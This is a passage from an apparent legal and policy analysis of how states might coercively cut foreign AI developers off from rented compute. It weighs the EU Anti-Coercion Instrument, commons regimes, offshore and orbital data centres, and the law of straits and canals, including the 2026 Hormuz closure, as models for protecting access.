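If Belmar belonged to the EU, it could ask the Commission to use the Anti-Coercion Instrument, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023). The instrument applies when a country outside the EU uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. Arden's order fits that definition closely. Schild, in *US Coercion and EU Responses*, concludes that American threats against the EU fit it too.

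According to the French Senate (2026), nobody has to prove a breach of WTO law, and an affected business can report suspected coercion to the Commission. The developer could therefore start the process but could not force the EU to act.

It is less clear whether harm to one developer would be enough. The German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Anti Coercion Instrument* argues that a measure's purpose and effect matter, even when its immediate commercial impact is small. But the regulation requires the EU to weigh the measure's severity, breadth and duration, and is meant to exclude cases without a serious impact. Arden's explicit demand that Belmar repeal a law would strengthen the case for finding coercion, because the EU must also consider how far the pressure intrudes on a member state's sovereignty.

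The Commission normally has four months to investigate. The Council then has up to ten weeks to decide, by qualified majority, whether coercion exists. The Commission may take another six months to assess whether to respond, while it negotiates with Arden, and can delay the response by up to three months. Pressure can work far sooner. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) describes an American proposal in February 2026 to cut the Swiss bank MBaer off from the dollar system. The bank was already appealing a Swiss order to revoke its licence. The day after the proposal, it dropped the appeal and went into liquidation.

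The instrument is more useful if Arden threatens the developer well before acting. The EU could then approve its response in advance, to take effect on the day Arden carried out the threat. The response could restrict imports, services or investment from Arden, though restricting Arden's cloud companies might leave European developers with even less compute. Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations* mentions another possibility, stopping supplies from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines. In mid-2026 Steptoe described the instrument as untested, so its value as a deterrent is still mostly a guess.

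The regulation is also evidence of what European governments think the law is. Its preamble treats serious economic coercion as already illegal under customary law, citing a United Nations declaration of 1970. That is hard to reconcile with a broad reading of the Nicaragua judgment. If the EU is right, it may use countermeasures against Arden and demand compensation, which it could pass on to the developer. Arden need not accept the EU's view, but Belmar's case would be stronger if enough other states did.

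### What the provider owes

All these duties fall on Arden, not on its provider. *From Non-Intervention to Positive Obligations* (Bayer, 2025) describes a basic tension in international law, which focuses on states although powerful private actors can also interfere in politics. If a provider dropped Belmar's developer on its own initiative, even to protest the tax, it would not violate the principle of non-intervention, though it might breach its contract or competition law.

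Chavez gives the example of SpaceX, which limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite service without needing an order from the US government. If the provider is obeying a binding order, the developer may have no claim against it, and Belmar has only a doubtful claim against Arden.

States sometimes have a duty to take reasonable care to stop people under their authority from harming other states. *From Compute to Coercion* suggests that states could meet this duty through the kind of record-keeping and access restrictions that Heim and colleagues propose for cloud providers. It does not claim that international law places such a duty directly on providers. This duty would do more to justify cutting developers off than to protect them. It would help Belmar's developer only if it were extended to require states to stop their companies from using compute to coerce foreign governments, and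 states have not clearly accepted that extension.

Arden's responsibility is easy to prove if it issues a written order. If an official instead makes a private phone call, and the provider relies on a contract clause that lets it end service at a government's request, Belmar would have to show that the provider acted on Arden's instructions or under its direction or control. Arden and the provider would hold the best evidence of this.

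## Could compute be treated as a global commons?

An ordinary data centre cannot be a global commons under international law, because a company owns it and it stands on a state's territory. Moving the machines onto ships or satellites would change little, because the state that registers a ship or satellite keeps legal authority over it, and the operator can still close a developer's account from land. Developers or governments could share a data centre as a commons in the economic sense if they first paid for one.

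Treating compute as a global commons is attractive because customary law leaves states largely free to withhold compute they control. States could not use a data centre for coercion if none of them controlled it.

### Three meanings of "commons"

In law, "global commons" usually refers to areas that no state may own, chiefly the high seas and outer space. Article II of the *Outer Space Treaty* (1967) rules out "national appropriation" of space by any means, and Article I leaves all states free to use it without discrimination. But these rules apply to space itself. Under Article VIII, launching a satellite does not affect who owns it, and the state that registered it keeps "jurisdiction and control". A state therefore has a right to launch its own satellites but no right to use anyone else's.

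The common heritage of mankind is a stricter status, under which no state may own a resource and its benefits are shared. Article 136 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives this status to the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which the convention calls "the Area", and its minerals. The convention's *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area* contains the main rules. Article 137 forbids any state, company or person from owning any part of the Area, and gives "mankind as a whole" all rights to its resources. The International Seabed Authority, to which all the convention's parties belong, acts on mankind's behalf. A mining company can own the minerals it brings up only if it follows the Authority's rules. Article 140 requires the Authority to share the financial benefits fairly, and Article 141 opens the Area to peaceful use by every state without discrimination.

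The Moon Agreement of 1979 applies the same status to the Moon and its natural resources. It covers orbits around the Moon but not around the Earth, so it would not apply to a data centre orbiting the Earth. The United States, Russia and China have never joined it.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom used "commons" differently. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals whose users had made their own rules for sharing them, sometimes for centuries. Villagers in Törbel, Switzerland, could send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. Ostrom was interested in resources that are hard to keep people out of and where whatever one person takes is no longer available to others. A government, a company or the users themselves could own the resource. Her examples included a shared mainframe computer.

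### Why ordinary data centres fail the legal tests

| Condition | Areas no state may own | Common heritage | Ostrom's commons | Rented compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | No state owns the area, but ships and satellites have owners | Nobody owns the resource until someone extracts it under the Authority's rules | Any kind of owner | The provider or its landlord owns the machines |
| Location | Outside every state | Outside every state | Usually inside one state | Inside a host state |
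| Rival use | Slight, except where traffic is heavy | Strong, since a mineral can be mined only once | Strong | Strong, since two developers cannot use the same chip time |
| Continuing work | None is needed for the area to exist | None is needed until mining starts | Often needed, as with canals | Constant power, cooling, repair and replacement |

A treaty could in theory declare data centres to be common heritage wherever they stand, but the host states would have to give up authority over part of their territory, and the owners would lose their property. Governments agreed on the seabed rules before anyone was mining there commercially, whereas technology companies have already invested heavily in data centres and would expect compensation.

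The best argument for treating compute as a global commons is that it may become as important to poorer countries as minerals, and a few companies control most of it. That is a reason to share the benefits, as Article 140 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires for deep-seabed mining. Governments could tax large data centres and use the money to rent compute for countries that have none, but the providers could still cut those countries off.

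Unlike seabed minerals, compute also lasts only if someone keeps replacing the equipment. If a 100,000-chip cluster costs $4 billion and its equipment lasts four years, the owner has to spend up to $1 billion a year to keep it the same size. An owner who expected to lose control of the machines would have little reason to spend that money.

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea required seabed mining companies to make their technology available, on commercial terms, to a mining enterprise run by the International Seabed Authority. The United States refused to sign, partly for that reason. A 1994 agreement dropped the requirement, but the United States has still not joined the convention. A duty to share AI chips would probably meet at least as much resistance, because the United States already restricts chip exports for security reasons.

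### Sharing compute like irrigation water

Among Ostrom's examples, irrigation is the closest to compute. Heavy use of a chip today hardly reduces what it can do tomorrow, whereas overfishing this year leaves fewer fish for next year. A cluster of 100,000 chips provides 16.8 million chip-hours every week, and unused ones are lost. Its users therefore have to agree on whose turn it is and who pays for upkeep, as farmers do with a canal.

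Compute differs in an important way from the commons Ostrom studied, because a provider can exclude a user with almost no effort. Ostrom's farmers and fishers needed rules partly because they could not easily keep others out. A compute commons would instead need an agreement that limits the power to exclude, and someone other than a single provider or government would have to run the control plane.

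Ostrom found that long-lasting commons tended to share certain features. It was clear who could use the resource, users helped make the rules, someone monitored them, penalties started small, disputes could be settled quickly and cheaply, and outside governments respected the users' right to organise. AI developers could copy most of these features, although competing companies might find it harder to trust each other than neighbouring farmers do. But they could not guarantee that governments would respect their arrangement. If a group of European developers shared a cluster run by an American company, the US government could still order the company to cut them off, even if the group allocated the chips well.

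Existing public compute schemes borrow some of these features. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, loosely defines public compute as government-funded access to compute for particular groups. The report draws on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts and sorts the schemes into four types: general-purpose supercomputers, machines built for AI, networks of smaller sites, and subsidies for renting compute from private companies.

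The schemes restrict who may use the machines, for example by nationality, size or scientific merit, and some require users to publish their results. Davies and Vipra recommend clear, public criteria for funding decisions, and independent bodies with members from universities, civil society and smaller companies to help manage the schemes and allocate resources. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, comes closest to an irrigation group. The EU pays half the cost and the participating countries pay the rest. Half of the capacity goes to researchers based in the EU, and member states control the other half.

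The government usually makes the final decisions about public compute, and it can withdraw its support. Britain paused a planned supercomputer estimated at £900 million, then promised new investment. Public ownership moves the power to cut off access from a company to a government, which might help a university that fears a foreign cut-off but not one in a dispute with its own government. Vouchers for private clouds leave that power with the company.

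Most of these schemes are also too small to replace a frontier developer's machines. The American pilot, the National AI Research Resource, combined $30 million of federal money with $80 million from companies. At the top rate in Anthropic's contract with xAI, $110 million would pay for less than three days of compute. Davies and Vipra found that most schemes mainly serve researchers, who often need only a few chips, so a modest public reserve could protect them much better than it could protect OpenAI or Anthropic.

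### Data centres at sea

A data centre on the high seas would have no host state. Panthalassa, a company in Oregon, is developing floating machines that generate electricity from waves, run AI on board and send the results ashore by satellite. They are designed to work hundreds of miles from land, and the company has built a full-scale prototype, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Compute on the High Seas* (2026). Widely separated machines with satellite links are poorly suited to training a large model, so they would mostly be used for inference.

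The law for such machines depends on whether they count as ships. McDonough Monroy, a researcher at Ghent University, examined this after Del Complex announced in October 2023 that it would build floating data centres to escape AI regulation and declare them sovereign states. Del Complex appears to have been an art project, but the same legal questions apply to real floating data centres. If a floating data centre can propel itself, as Panthalassa's are meant to, it is probably a ship. Under Article 92 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship sails under one state's flag and is normally subject to that state's exclusive jurisdiction on the high seas.

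If the data centre is an artificial island instead, the convention is less explicit about who has jurisdiction. McDonough Monroy infers from the convention's pollution rules that the state responsible for the island does. Within 200 nautical miles of shore, the coastal state has the exclusive right to authorise artificial islands.

A ship that refused every flag would be worse off, because any state's warships could board it to check its status. McDonough Monroy thinks all states might then be able to enforce their laws on it, though international lawyers disagree about how much a state may do after boarding. Declaring independence would not help either. No country has recognized Sealand, a former British sea fort in the North Sea whose occupants declared it a state.

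The common heritage rules do not apply to a floating data centre, even one directly above the Area (the seabed beyond national jurisdiction), because Article 135 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea leaves the legal status of the water above unchanged. A ship's right to sail there also does not oblige its owner to serve any customer.

An American company that registered a floating data centre under a friendly flag, such as Panama's, would still be subject to US orders. The US Coast Guard would normally need Panama's consent to board the ship on the high seas, but the US government could order the company's staff in America to close a customer's account. Panama could also give the company orders about the ship, so the company would answer to two governments instead of one. The ship would also need a satellite link and, eventually, a port or a supply vessel for repairs, and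 whoever controlled those could interrupt the service.

### Data centres in orbit

Plans for orbital data centres are much larger. On 25 November 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellite communications, conditionally approved Starmind, SpaceX's plan to launch up to one million solar-powered satellites to run AI. The FCC rejected objections from Amazon, Viasat and astronomers, who had warned about collisions and debris, among other concerns (Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026)). Blue Origin has applied to launch 51,600 satellites, Google plans to launch satellites with AI chips as early as 2027, and the Chinese company Adaspace has a similar project, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026).

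Starmind is a long way from replacing data centres on land. CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* reports that SpaceX expects to start launching as early as 2028. SpaceX's licence requires one working satellite by November 2033 and 100,000 by November 2035. Libnanews' *SpaceX* (2026) calculates that if SpaceX waited until the first deadline, it would have to add about 137 satellites a day to meet the second. Operators worldwide launched just over 4,000 payloads in 2025, about 11 a day.

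Article VI of the *Outer Space Treaty* requires each state to authorise and continuously supervise its companies' activities in space, so the American government must supervise these satellites. Starmind's authorisation lapses if SpaceX misses its deadlines, according to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). The FCC required the satellites to have an American licence, although it declined to carry out an environmental review partly because it considers activity in space to be outside US territory, according to РБК-Україна's *SpaceX хоче вивести на орбіту мільйон супутників Starmind*.

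It is unclear how far the FCC's own power extends. Its approval covers backup radio links for communication, tracking and command, while the satellites will mainly use lasers (TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*). Mondaq's *Bringing Order to Orbit* notes that orbital computing raises questions about the agency's authority beyond radio. That uncertainty would give a developer little protection, because SpaceX is an American company and the government could use other laws against it.

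A foreign developer might try to avoid this by owning satellites and registering them at home. Under the Registration Convention of 1975, only a "launching state" can register a satellite, meaning a state that launches it, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. If a French developer hired SpaceX to launch its satellites from Florida, the United States would be a launching state. France might be one too, but lawyers disagree about whether a private company's purchase of a launch counts as the state arranging it. If both were launching states, they would have to agree on which of them registered the satellites.

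Registration in France would give France jurisdiction, but perhaps little practical control. *In Search of the Current Legal Status of the Registration* (Aoki, 2010) points out that a registry state often cannot revoke a licence or fine an operator because it lacks actual control over the satellite. If SpaceX ran the French satellites from California, France would have legal authority over machines that SpaceX could switch off.

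The satellites also need links to the ground. Starmind will send data by laser to SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which will pass it to "authorized earth stations on the ground", according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). A country could interrupt service on its territory by refusing to authorise a station there, but the satellites would keep running and could send their results to stations elsewhere. The company running the relay network has more control over access than any one country. Starcloud, another company planning orbital data centres, has chosen Starlink's laser links, according to Carroll's trade publication, *Converge! Network Digest*. Since SpaceX has merged with xAI, Starcloud's customers could depend on a competing AI developer for their connection.

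| Who could stop the service | Data centre on land | Ship on the high seas | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with authority over the machine | Host state | Flag state | Registry state |
| State with authority over the provider | Home state | Home state | Home state |
| Who could reach the machine physically | Host state | Flag state, or a port state when it docks | Hardly anyone |
| Who could cut the connection | Telecoms carriers and the host state | Satellite operator and states with ground stations | Relay network and states with ground stations |

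Moving compute into orbit would mainly remove the host state, which could help or hurt a developer. An American developer would no longer risk a foreign government sealing the data center or cutting its power. A Kenyan developer would lose whatever protection it got from having the machines in Kenya, where the government could at least bargain with the provider. Starmind would make most developers outside the United States more dependent on the US government.

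Data may also pass through satellites registered in several countries. *From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence* (2026) proposes software that would route each job according to the laws that apply, including lists of permitted operators. The software would help providers obey privacy laws, but a government could also use it to exclude a developer from the whole network by having that developer removed from the list.

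### The proposed "International Data Commons"

In March 2026, the AI governance advocate Vishal Sharma called on the United Nations to protect orbital compute by designating certain bands of orbit as "International Data Commons" (*Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance*, JURIST). International agreements would stop any one country or company from unilaterally controlling critical computing infrastructure there. Sharma also wants the satellites to carry tamper-resistant software that proves they comply with privacy laws on Earth, since an inspector cannot visit them.

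Sharma is right that a country may struggle to enforce its laws on its citizens' data in orbit. But a government can still shut down an orbital AI system if the satellite's operator answers to it, so he is wrong to describe such systems as immune to governments' "kill-switches". Orbit makes it harder for other governments to intervene, so a developer facing coercive denial would have fewer sources of help.

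Designating a band of orbit as a commons would not by itself change who controls the satellites in it. Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty gives the registry state control over each satellite, even though no state may own any part of space. To protect developers, a new treaty would have to forbid the registry state from cutting off a customer except on agreed grounds. It would also have to bind the provider's home state, which could otherwise order the provider's staff on the ground to cut the customer off. And it would have to cover relay networks and ground stations, because a developer loses its compute if it cannot reach the satellite.

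The UN could not impose these changes on the United States or China. Under Article XV of the *Outer Space Treaty*, an amendment takes effect once a majority of the parties accept it, but it binds only those that do. The countries with the most satellites could refuse the amendment. The zone would then protect developers only from countries with little compute to withhold.

Willing states could create a partial commons without an amendment by owning satellites together, as states once did for communications through Intelsat. The Registration Convention allows an intergovernmental organisation to take on a launching state's duties if it formally accepts them and most of its members have joined both that convention and the *Outer Space Treaty*. The European Space Agency has done so. If such an organisation ran its own control plane, no single member could close a developer's account unless the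 organisation's rules allowed it. The organisation would still have to buy chips and launches, for now probably many of them from American companies.

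## Do the rules that keep seas, straits and canals open fit compute?

Only some of these rules fit compute. The rules for straits mainly require coastal states to leave ships alone, but a developer has compute only while a provider keeps supplying it. Canal treaties fit better because a canal also needs someone to run it. With few changes, a compute treaty could borrow their rules on equal treatment, war and grounds for closure. But a developer can't use a rented machine without the provider's consent, whereas a ship can sometimes get through a strait without the consent of the coastal state.

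Passage through a sea, strait or canal is more like access to compute than access to a finished model. A shipowner brings the ship and cargo and needs only the route, much as a developer brings code and data and needs only the machines. Someone who wants to use a finished model is more like a customer trying to buy the cargo.

### Grotius and the free sea

The Dutch lawyer Hugo Grotius published *Mare Liberum* ("The Free Sea") in 1609. Portugal claimed the sole right to sail to the East Indies, and Grotius defended the Dutch East India Company's right to trade there. He argued that nobody can occupy the sea, and that one ship's passage leaves enough sea for everyone else. He seems to have made an exception for coastal waters that a state could control from land, according to the Max Planck Encyclopedia of Public International Law's *Innocent Passage*.

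Neither of these reasons applies to compute, since companies own the data centres and developers compete for the same chips.

Another part of Grotius's argument fits compute better. He held that every nation is free to trade with every other, so Portugal had no right to stop the Dutch from trading with Asian rulers who wanted their business. Hegseth similarly interfered as an outsider when he tried to keep Amazon and Google from dealing with Anthropic. But this principle does not help a developer whose provider would rather not serve it. A home state could also answer that it is regulating its own companies, which Portugal was not.

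The doctrine of free seas suited some countries much better than others. *Territoriality from the Sea* (2025) argues that Grotius designed it to serve Dutch commerce and colonisation, and that John Selden's reply, a defence of closed seas, served England in the same way. An open-access rule for compute could have a similar bias, because it would be worth most to developers that can already afford to rent 100,000 chips.

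### How far each regime allows closure

Later law replaced Grotius's general freedom with separate rules for different waters.

| Regime | Who may pass | When may the state in control stop them? |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent passage through coastal waters | Ships of all states | Temporarily, in a stated area, if its security requires it |
| Transit passage through international straits | Ships and aircraft of all states | Never, if they keep moving and threaten no force |
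| Landlocked states' access to the sea | Their people and goods | When its agreement with the landlocked state allows |
| Suez Convention (1888) | All ships, in peace and war | Never by blockade, though Egypt may defend itself |
| Montreux Convention (1936) | Merchant ships, and warships within limits | Mostly warships, in wartime or under threat of war |
| Panama neutrality treaty (1977) | All ships, in peace and war | Never, if they pay the tolls and follow the canal's rules |

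A state is sovereign over the sea within 12 nautical miles of its coast, but it must allow foreign ships innocent passage, meaning passage that does not harm its peace, good order or security. It may suspend this right only temporarily, in specified areas and without discriminating among foreign ships. The suspension must be essential for the state's security, and it takes effect only after the state publishes it. The United Nations' *Suspension of innocent passage* lists more than 60 notices since December 2004, all but two from Mexico. Either suspensions are rare or most states do not report them.

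Transit passage is stronger. *Straits Used for International Navigation*, Part III of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, prohibits anyone from impeding it (Article 38) or suspending it (Article 44). Coastal states may still regulate ships in a strait, but only for a few listed purposes, such as safety, pollution, fishing and customs. Their rules may not discriminate "in form or in fact", or have the practical effect of denying passage. The right does not apply in straits that have an equally convenient route through open sea.

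Landlocked states have a weaker right, although they more closely resemble a country without data centres. Article 125 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea gives them access to the sea and freedom of transit across their neighbours' territory. But they must agree terms with each neighbour, which may protect its own "legitimate interests". The 1965 *Convention on Transit Trade of Land-locked States* also relies on agreement between the two countries.

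A transit guarantee can be worth little, as Nepal found in 1989. Its trade and transit treaties with India expired that March, during a dispute partly over Nepal's purchase of Chinese weapons, and India closed most of the border crossings for more than a year. A developer whose provider declines to renew its contract during an unrelated dispute would be in much the same position.

The Suez Convention requires the canal to be open to every ship, "in time of war as in time of peace". Britain, which controlled Egypt, kept enemy ships out in both world wars. After 1948 Egypt barred Israeli ships, citing self-defence, and ignored a 1951 Security Council resolution calling for it to stop. The canal was closed to all ships from 1967 to 1975 because it was the front line between the Egyptian and Israeli armies.

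Countries have followed the Montreux Convention more closely, perhaps because it demands less of Turkey. It covers the straits between the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. If Turkey is neutral in a war, it must bar the warring countries' warships, except those returning to base, and let merchant ships pass. Turkey applied this rule to Russia and Ukraine in 2022. If Turkey itself is at war, it may also stop the enemy's merchant ships and neutral ships that help the enemy.

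Turkey may control the passage of all warships if it considers itself in imminent danger of war. The treaty required Turkey to withdraw its measures if two-thirds of the League of Nations Council and most of the treaty's signatories found them unjustified. The League dissolved in 1946 and no other body took over this role, so Turkey's judgment is now much harder to challenge.

The Panama treaty opens the canal to all ships "on terms of entire equality". The United States reserved the right to use force to reopen it, a right that no other treaty in the table gives an outside state. However, equal terms do not guarantee every ship a prompt crossing. During a drought in late 2023, the canal authority cut daily crossings from about 36 to 22 and auctioned some of the places. One company paid nearly $4 million to avoid the queue. A treaty guaranteeing equal access to compute would likewise not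 ensure that every developer got enough when chips were scarce.

### What the courts enforced

The *Wimbledon* case (1923) concerned the Kiel Canal in Germany. In March 1921 Germany refused passage to the *Wimbledon*, a British steamship that a French company had chartered to carry munitions to Poland. Germany said it had to stay neutral between Poland and Soviet Russia, but the Treaty of Versailles required it to keep the canal open, on equal terms, to ships of all nations at peace with Germany. Britain, France, Italy and Japan sued Germany in the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice.

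The Court ruled against Germany by nine votes to three. It held that a state exercises its sovereignty when it promises to keep a canal open, so Germany could not cite sovereignty as a reason to break that promise. The treaty's only relevant exception was for countries at war with Germany, and the Court would not add another for neutrality. Germany owned the canal and had to operate its locks, so the ruling shows that a state can bind itself to keep providing a service on its own territory, which is encouraging for a compute treaty.

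The remedy was much less impressive. The ship waited 11 days and then spent two more going around Denmark. The Court ruled 29 months after the refusal and awarded about 140,000 French francs. Germany apparently never paid, because the Allied war reparations commission withheld permission. A shipper with a two-day detour can wait that long for a judgment, but a developer that needs 12 weeks to find other machines may not survive the wait.

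The *Corfu Channel* case (1949) concerned a natural strait. Two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice held that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. It also held that Albania could not forbid innocent passage through an international strait in peacetime or require ships to get permission first.

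Albania had argued that the strait was of minor importance because ships could go another way. The Court considered it enough that the strait joined two parts of the high seas and that international shipping used it. A similar rule for compute would help developers, because the *Bronner* test in EU competition law requires a customer to prove that it has no workable substitute.

Three weeks after the explosions, Britain swept the strait for mines without Albania's consent. The Court unanimously found that this violated Albanian sovereignty, even though Britain said it was collecting evidence. So a state may exercise its right of passage, but may not take over the coastal state's waters to secure it. If Belmar, the country in the earlier example, hacked into the provider's control plane to restore its developer's account, that would be more like Britain's minesweeping than its destroyers'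 passage through the strait.

Albania refused to pay the £843,947 that the Court awarded. The two countries settled in 1992 for $2 million.

### Passage and compute compared

| Question | Strait | Canal | Rented compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the owner act? | Hardly, except to warn of dangers | Yes, to dredge it, guide ships and run any locks | Yes, constantly |
| Does one user leave less for others? | Rarely | Yes, when it is full | Yes, when the machines are full |
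| Can outsiders see a denial? | Usually | Yes | Often not, because it may look like an outage or a shortage |
| Can the user proceed without consent? | Yes, at some risk | Rarely | No |
| How fast can access return? | Hours after a decision, but weeks or longer if there are mines | Hours, or years if there is a war | Minutes if the machines are still free, and months if they are not |
| Can the owner inspect the activity? | It sees the ship, but has little right to stop and search it | It checks the ship and its papers | It sees how much compute the developer uses, but usually not what for |

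How quickly access can be restored depends on whether someone else has taken the capacity. A strait is still available when a government decides to reopen it, but a cloud provider may already have rented the developer's machines to another customer.

A passing ship mostly endangers the waters around it, while a model trained to help make biological weapons could do harm anywhere. An unconditional right like transit passage would therefore go too far for compute. Innocent passage fits better, because it depends on the user doing no harm and lets the coastal state suspend passage briefly if it publishes the suspension. But the coastal state also first decides what counts as harmful. A provider or its home state would be just as tempted to abuse that power, so a compute treaty would also need quick independent review.

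### Which rules carry over

The rule against discrimination transfers most easily to compute. The strait rules' phrase "in form or in fact" would be useful in a compute treaty because a government can write a neutrally worded rule that affects only one developer. For example, Arden, the provider's home state in the earlier example, might require extra licences for "any AI company with more than 40,000 rented chips in a country with a digital services tax". Only Belmar's leading developer meets that description, although the rule doesn't name it. A court applying the strait rules would look at the practical effect.

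A closed list of grounds for restricting access would also work for compute. Coastal states may regulate ships in a strait for safety or pollution, but not to win a trade dispute. A compute treaty could let states restrict access only on listed grounds, such as weapons development, cyberattacks or theft of the machines' output. Arden's demand that Belmar repeal a tax would then be unlawful, however Arden described its economic interests. After the *Wimbledon* judgment, Arden could not expect a court to add grounds that the treaty left out. But governments would probably insist on a broad security exception, and most disputes would then be about that exception.

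The wartime rules need more adjustment. Under a rule modeled on Montreux, a home state at war could cut off the enemy's developers but would have to keep serving neutral developers that were not helping the enemy. At sea, a warring country may seize neutral cargo as contraband if it is bound for the enemy and would contribute to the enemy's war effort. A trained model has no fixed destination, because a neutral developer can send copies to anyone after the war begins. Under the treaty, developers would therefore have to be judged by their customers and security precautions, which are harder to assess than a ship's papers.

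### What fails when the operator is far away

A strait stays open unless a coastal state acts to close it by sending boats, laying mines or firing on ships. Rented compute, by contrast, stops if the provider does nothing. A compute guarantee therefore has to commit the provider to keep running the service, while a promise not to interfere is enough to keep a strait open.

Canals show that such a promise is possible, and that a host state can sometimes take over the work. In July 1956 Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. In September most of the foreign pilots who guided ships through it walked out, which many people expected to stop traffic. Egypt kept the canal running with the pilots who stayed and new recruits. A country that seized a foreign company's data centre would have more trouble, because it would not have the provider's control plane. A developer also may not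 know why its training run keeps failing, whereas a ship's crew could see whether Egypt's pilots were doing the job.

### What the controlling states got in return

According to *The Strait of Hormuz, shipping, and law* (Weller, April 2026), coastal states accepted transit passage in exchange for wider territorial seas. The 1982 convention let them extend their waters from three nautical miles to 12, which placed some 138 more straits under national control, but it required them to let everyone through.

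The Montreux Convention let Turkey fortify its straits again, and Panama got ownership of its canal. Germany had accepted the Kiel rules as a defeated power, and it repudiated them in 1936.

The strongest states also wanted open straits for themselves. *Whoever Rules the Waves Rules the World* (2026) recounts how the United States and the Soviet Union worked together during the Cold War to secure broad passage rights, because their large navies needed to cross other countries' waters. There is no such common interest in compute. The United States controls most of the world's supply and has little need for anyone else's, so it would gain little from a general right of access. Other countries would have to offer it something it does need in exchange, such as sites, electricity or chipmaking machines.

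### Krishnamurthy's case for a maritime model

Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Anchoring Digital Sovereignty*, proposes using the law of the sea to limit states' authority online. Most governments and scholars think current law makes a state as sovereign over the internet on its territory as over anything else there. Krishnamurthy acknowledges that this view prevails, but thinks it gives states too much freedom to split the internet into national networks. A coastal state's authority weakens with distance from shore, and other countries keep rights in its waters. Up to 200 nautical miles out, for example, it controls fishing and mining but not ordinary navigation. Krishnamurthy wants states to have similar layers of limited authority online, subject to other people's digital rights.

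The proposal is about regulating the internet, but it suggests a useful rule for compute. If an American company runs a data centre in Kenya for a Kenyan developer, the United States could keep authority over the company for listed purposes, such as preventing weapons development, but would have no general power to end the service. This would deal with the overlapping authority of home and host states better than giving either full control.

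One objection is that compute looks even less like a sea than the internet does. Krishnamurthy argues that people experience cyberspace as a distinct place, but a training cluster is a building with a postal address. Distance is also hard to define. At sea, states measure it from a baseline along the coast. In the Kenyan example, the chips and the developer are in Kenya, while the company and perhaps its control plane are in the United States, so the distance depends on which of them is used as the baseline under the treaty.

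Limited rights also cause disputes about their limits. *Whoever Rules the Waves Rules the World* describes how the United States and China disagree about what a coastal state may control within its 200-mile zone. The proposal also limits only states, so a provider could still drop a developer for its own reasons unless the treaty also required governments to regulate providers.

The law of the sea may be moving away from openness. *Territoriality from the Sea* argues that closed seas are returning, partly because rich countries use digital surveillance to enforce their borders far offshore.

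### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz after the United States and Israel attacked the country on 28 February 2026. The strait is 21 nautical miles wide at its narrowest point, where Iranian and Omani waters meet, and about a fifth of the world's oil normally passes through it.

Most international lawyers think transit passage binds every state as customary law, although neither Iran nor the United States has joined the 1982 convention. According to a post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, the right is less certain because Iran has objected to it since signing the convention and has consistently recognised only innocent passage. A state that objects from the start can sometimes avoid being bound by a new custom. But even then Iran would have no general power to close the strait, because the *Corfu Channel* judgment had already protected innocent passage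 through international straits in peacetime. Iran also cites the war as a justification. Weller accepts that Iran may attack American warships and seize contraband, but says it may not attack neutral merchant ships or block their passage.

The Security Council backed the shippers but gave them little practical help. *Resolution 2817* (2026), which passed on 11 March by 13 votes to none, condemned attempts to close the strait and called on Iran to stop, but authorised no action if Iran refused. On 7 April Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution, which had 11 votes in favour, that would have encouraged countries to coordinate naval escorts, according to Global Issues' *Security Council* (2026).

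In March Iran was asking some ships for up to $2 million a voyage (El Wardany, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026, *Iran Imposes $2M 'Toll' on Ships Transiting Strait of Hormuz*). Weller notes that ships from friendly states apparently paid nothing, and that the law forbids both the toll and the discrimination. By June ships had to apply to a new Iranian authority for a pass that covered one crossing and expired after five days. They also needed Iranian insurance, which was free at first, and had to follow a route along Iran's coast (The Spokesman-Review, *Iran floats 'insurance fees' and asserts control over Hormuz*). A developer that rents compute needs similar permission every time it starts a machine.

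Traffic recovered somewhat after an interim deal in June, but the truce broke down in July. Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026) reported that 17 tankers had been struck between 1 and 26 November. Late that month, the US Navy was helping about 32 ships a day to cross, compared with average traffic of 138 ships a day in 2025.

The number of crossings is uncertain because many ships turn off their tracking signals to avoid attack. International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Latest* (2026) cites one tracker that recorded two crossings on 15 November and another that showed nearly six a day, while an advocacy group estimated about 28 a day under American protection. Inspectors would find it much harder to count developers whom cloud providers had quietly turned away.

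On 1 December, Iran was still refusing to reopen the Strait of Hormuz to normal shipping until the United States lifted its blockade of Iranian ports and ended the war, according to The Straits Times' *Iran says three tankers hit naval mines near the Strait of Hormuz*. This coercive denial of passage had lasted 40 weeks by 5 December, with interruptions.

The legal right still had some practical value. Shipping associations cited maritime custom when they urged their members not to pay Iran (Kurdistan24's *Fees for the Strait* (2026)), and the United States invoked freedom of navigation to justify its escorts. Countries far from the Gulf also have a reason to defend the rule. The US Army War College's *In Dire Straits* warns that China could use an Iranian precedent to restrict traffic through the Taiwan Strait. But Braw (2026), in *The crisis in the Strait of Hormuz is a heavy blow*, argues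 that Iran's case is stronger because the United States, China and Russia have all violated or undermined the convention.

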